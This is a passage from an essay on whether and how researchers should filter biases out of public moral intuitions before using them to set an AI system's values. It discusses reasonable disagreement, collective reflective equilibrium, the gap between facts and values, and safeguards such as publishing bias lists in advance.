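4. The brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. If closeness is irrelevant, intuitions that respond to it are suspect whatever part of the brain produces them, and the claim that it is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition.

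The last and most serious worry applies to debiasing in general. Berker allows that brain research may suggest where to look for the factors that influence people, but somebody still has to judge whether those factors matter. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) called Berker's paper a thoughtful critique and began a reply.

In 2014 Greene argued that people should trust conscious reasoning over automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, as many questions about AI are. His view is more plausible than a general attack on emotion, but it is hard to turn into a rule for filtering answers. Conscious reasoning has to start from some view of what matters, and when Schwitzgebel and Cushman told philosophers to reflect, the effects of order and wording remained. Filtering could also change the results a great deal. In one of the experiments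 that Demaree-Cotton collected, more than half of participants did not find it acceptable to push the man, and a developer who followed Singer and Greene would discount their answers.

Huemer sorts intuitions by how general they are. According to Yeo, he thinks judgments about concrete cases are more likely to reflect emotion, evolution or upbringing, while abstract ones are more likely to come from rational reflection. He is most confident in formal principles, such as the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

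Cecchini and colleagues disagree, and refuse to rank intuitions by their generality. They accept that general intuitions attract wider agreement, but these also tend to be vague, and people can form them by overgeneralizing from a few typical cases. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. Judgments about which facts matter seem steadier than verdicts, but in one of two studies, the order of presentation affected philosophers' support for a general principle, the doctrine of double effect. Huemer's safest principles also have very little content, so nobody can work out from the logic of "better than" which patient should get a kidney.

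### When a disagreement is reasonable

Some disagreements should remain even if every bias were filtered out. Cecchini and colleagues call these reasonable intuition conflicts and set three conditions for them. The two intuitions must favor opposing cooperative views of an AI application. Both must be "provably unbiased", meaning that they do not come merely from personal interest, social prejudice or systematic mistakes about the information. Both must also be supported by compelling moral reasons. In one of their examples, about marketing algorithms, some people think consumers should be free to trade their personal data for a benefit, so letting them opt out is enough. Others worry about privacy and manipulation, and think companies should collect nothing until a consumer opts in.

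If "provably" is taken literally, no intuition will meet the second condition. Researchers can test only for biases they have thought of, and a test that finds nothing can't rule out a small effect. Suppose they give two wordings of the marketing question to two groups of 770 people, and exactly half of each group favors opting in. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +5 percentage points. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 19,000 people in each group. Even then, the researchers would have ruled out only a shift of more than a point in the averages from one change of wording.

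Personal interest is even harder to exclude. People who want private self-driving cars may already own cars, and people who want automated buses may not be able to afford a car. Their views could come from self-interest or from a better understanding of their own needs. The same intuition may also be self-serving in one person and sincere in another.

A weaker condition would be workable. Researchers could say which tests for which biases an intuition passed, and give the size of any effect they could not rule out. This would also show politicians how much the intuitions on each side of a disagreement had been tested.

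But it would not settle which disagreements are reasonable. Someone who thinks it is a mistake to distinguish acts from omissions will call the participant who wants the car to go straight on biased, while someone who thinks the distinction matters will say that her disagreement with her opponents is reasonable. The third condition has the same problem, because people will disagree about which reasons are compelling. Researchers with a long list of biases will therefore leave fewer questions to politics than researchers with a short one.

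### Whether the filtered answers still speak for people

Cecchini and colleagues want the public to help choose an AI system's values, partly because that would make the choice more legitimate. The more researchers change people's answers, the weaker this justification becomes, but the kind of change also matters. If a woman accepts that the order of two questions shouldn't matter, and learns that it changed her answer, a researcher who removes the effect is helping her apply her own standard. If she thinks that a mother may put her own child first, and the researcher removes that preference, he is overruling her, and although he may be right to do so, he can't present the result as her view.

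Rini's regress also matters less when researchers only help people apply their own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the regress applies most clearly to attempts to show that a judgment misses the moral truth. A researcher who asks whether people apply their own standards consistently needs them to agree that a factor is irrelevant, but she doesn't have to prove that it is.

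The bioethicists Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a procedure called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which combines public opinion with ethical theory. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. In the collective version, as Cecchini and colleagues describe it, data on public attitudes inform deliberation about policy. Researchers first check the attitudes for bias and prejudice, and policymakers then look for an "overlapping consensus" between the public and the major ethical theories. For instance, if most people, consequentialists and deontologists all agreed that a hospital's AI system should not lie to patients, policymakers could adopt that rule without deciding which theory is right.

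This gives a policy two sources of support. But Cecchini and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't explain in enough detail how to remove bias, and they doubt that consensus is always possible. Consensus will probably be missing where guidance is most needed, since the ethical theories disagree about the self-driving car too.

People might also accept a result they dislike if they trusted the method that produced it. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 Americans on ways to settle moral disagreements, such as democracy and debates between experts. Participants generally agreed that these methods would produce good social policy, especially in an imagined future society whose members were brilliant, well educated and well-intentioned. For most methods, they still agreed when asked to suppose that the result contradicted their own view on abortion, although agreement was lower.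 However, they also tended to expect the methods to lead to views like their own.

A follow-up survey tested whether different descriptions would weaken the result. Simple wording changes made little difference, but support fell when the description stressed that the decision-makers held different political or moral views, or reminded participants that people have flaws. It fell much further when benevolent AI systems replaced the wise humans, even though their intelligence and good intentions were described in almost the same way. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people may be willing to defer as long as trustworthy humans stay in control.

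The survey results give some support to letting human reflection shape an AI system's values. They support debiasing less, because the surveys did not ask whether researchers may alter people's answers before counting them. It is also easy to agree in a questionnaire to accept an unwelcome result, and someone who strongly opposes abortion might feel differently if the decision were real.

### Facts about people and claims about what is right

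Kim and colleagues make a more basic objection, which would apply even if everyone accepted the procedure. Facts about what people value don't by themselves show what anyone ought to do. The fact that few people are honest, for example, doesn't make dishonesty right. To get from survey results to a moral conclusion, a developer needs a moral premise, and the obvious one is that machines ought to reflect people's observed values. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people often behave badly, and whole societies have accepted slavery.

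The objection is serious for any developer who simply fits a model to people's answers. Cecchini and colleagues can reply that they don't do this, since they assume some moral norms and look for reasons behind the intuitions. But Kim and colleagues, discussing a project that used the intuitions of professional ethicists, also ask why developers who will judge the results by principles they already hold don't use those principles from the start.

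Nobody has moral principles complete enough to rely on alone. A hospital may be sure that it must not discriminate by race and still not know how many years on the waiting list should outweigh a difference in age. It can use its conviction about race to check people's answers, and use those answers to help decide how to weigh waiting time against age. The answers are then evidence about what is right but don't determine it, so the hospital can reject them if there are better reasons against them.

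Kim and colleagues instead start from principles of generalization, utility and respect for autonomy, and use observed facts about people to find out whether an action satisfies them. For instance, a principle might forbid an app to use people's data without their consent, and a survey could show what users believe they have agreed to. This keeps facts and values separate, but somebody still has to choose the principles, and people who disagree about omissions or loyalty will probably disagree about that choice too.

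### Safeguards

Since researchers can't avoid making moral assumptions, they should make them easy to see and challenge. The simplest safeguard is to publish the list of biases before collecting any answers, with a reason for each entry and the planned correction. Otherwise they could add a bias later to dismiss results they dislike. People who disagree about ethics should help write the list. A consequentialist and a deontologist would both count the effect of question order as a bias, but they would disagree about the distinction between acts and omissions, so the researchers would know to treat that entry separately.

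Researchers should then publish the original answers next to the corrected ones, and repeat the analysis with several defensible lists of biases. If a policy wins with every list, the choice of list matters little. In the self-driving car example, no option wins with all four lists, so the developer should disclose that the car's behavior depends on a disputed moral assumption. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* proposes a related safeguard for philosophers, a version of reflective equilibrium that includes a check for the influence of bias. Cecchini and colleagues add that mixed experimental results may reflect reasonable disagreement, so researchers should not generalize from them too quickly.

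Participants should have a say as well. Researchers could ask them at the start whether a factor ought to count, before they know how it will affect their answers. At the end, each participant could see her original answer, the corrected one and the reason for the change, and choose which answer to keep.

A participant's decision to accept a correction is informative only if she isn't just deferring to the researchers. They could test this by showing some participants a sham correction, in which the answer has changed for no good reason, and telling them the truth afterward. If 80% accept the real corrections and 30% accept the sham ones, most people are probably judging the reasons. But if 75% accept the sham ones, their approval of the real ones means little.

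Some participants will reject a correction that the researchers are unwilling to give up. For example, a man may insist that patients of his own race should come first. The researchers should exclude his preference, but record that they overruled him on grounds of equality and report how many others they overruled for the same reason.
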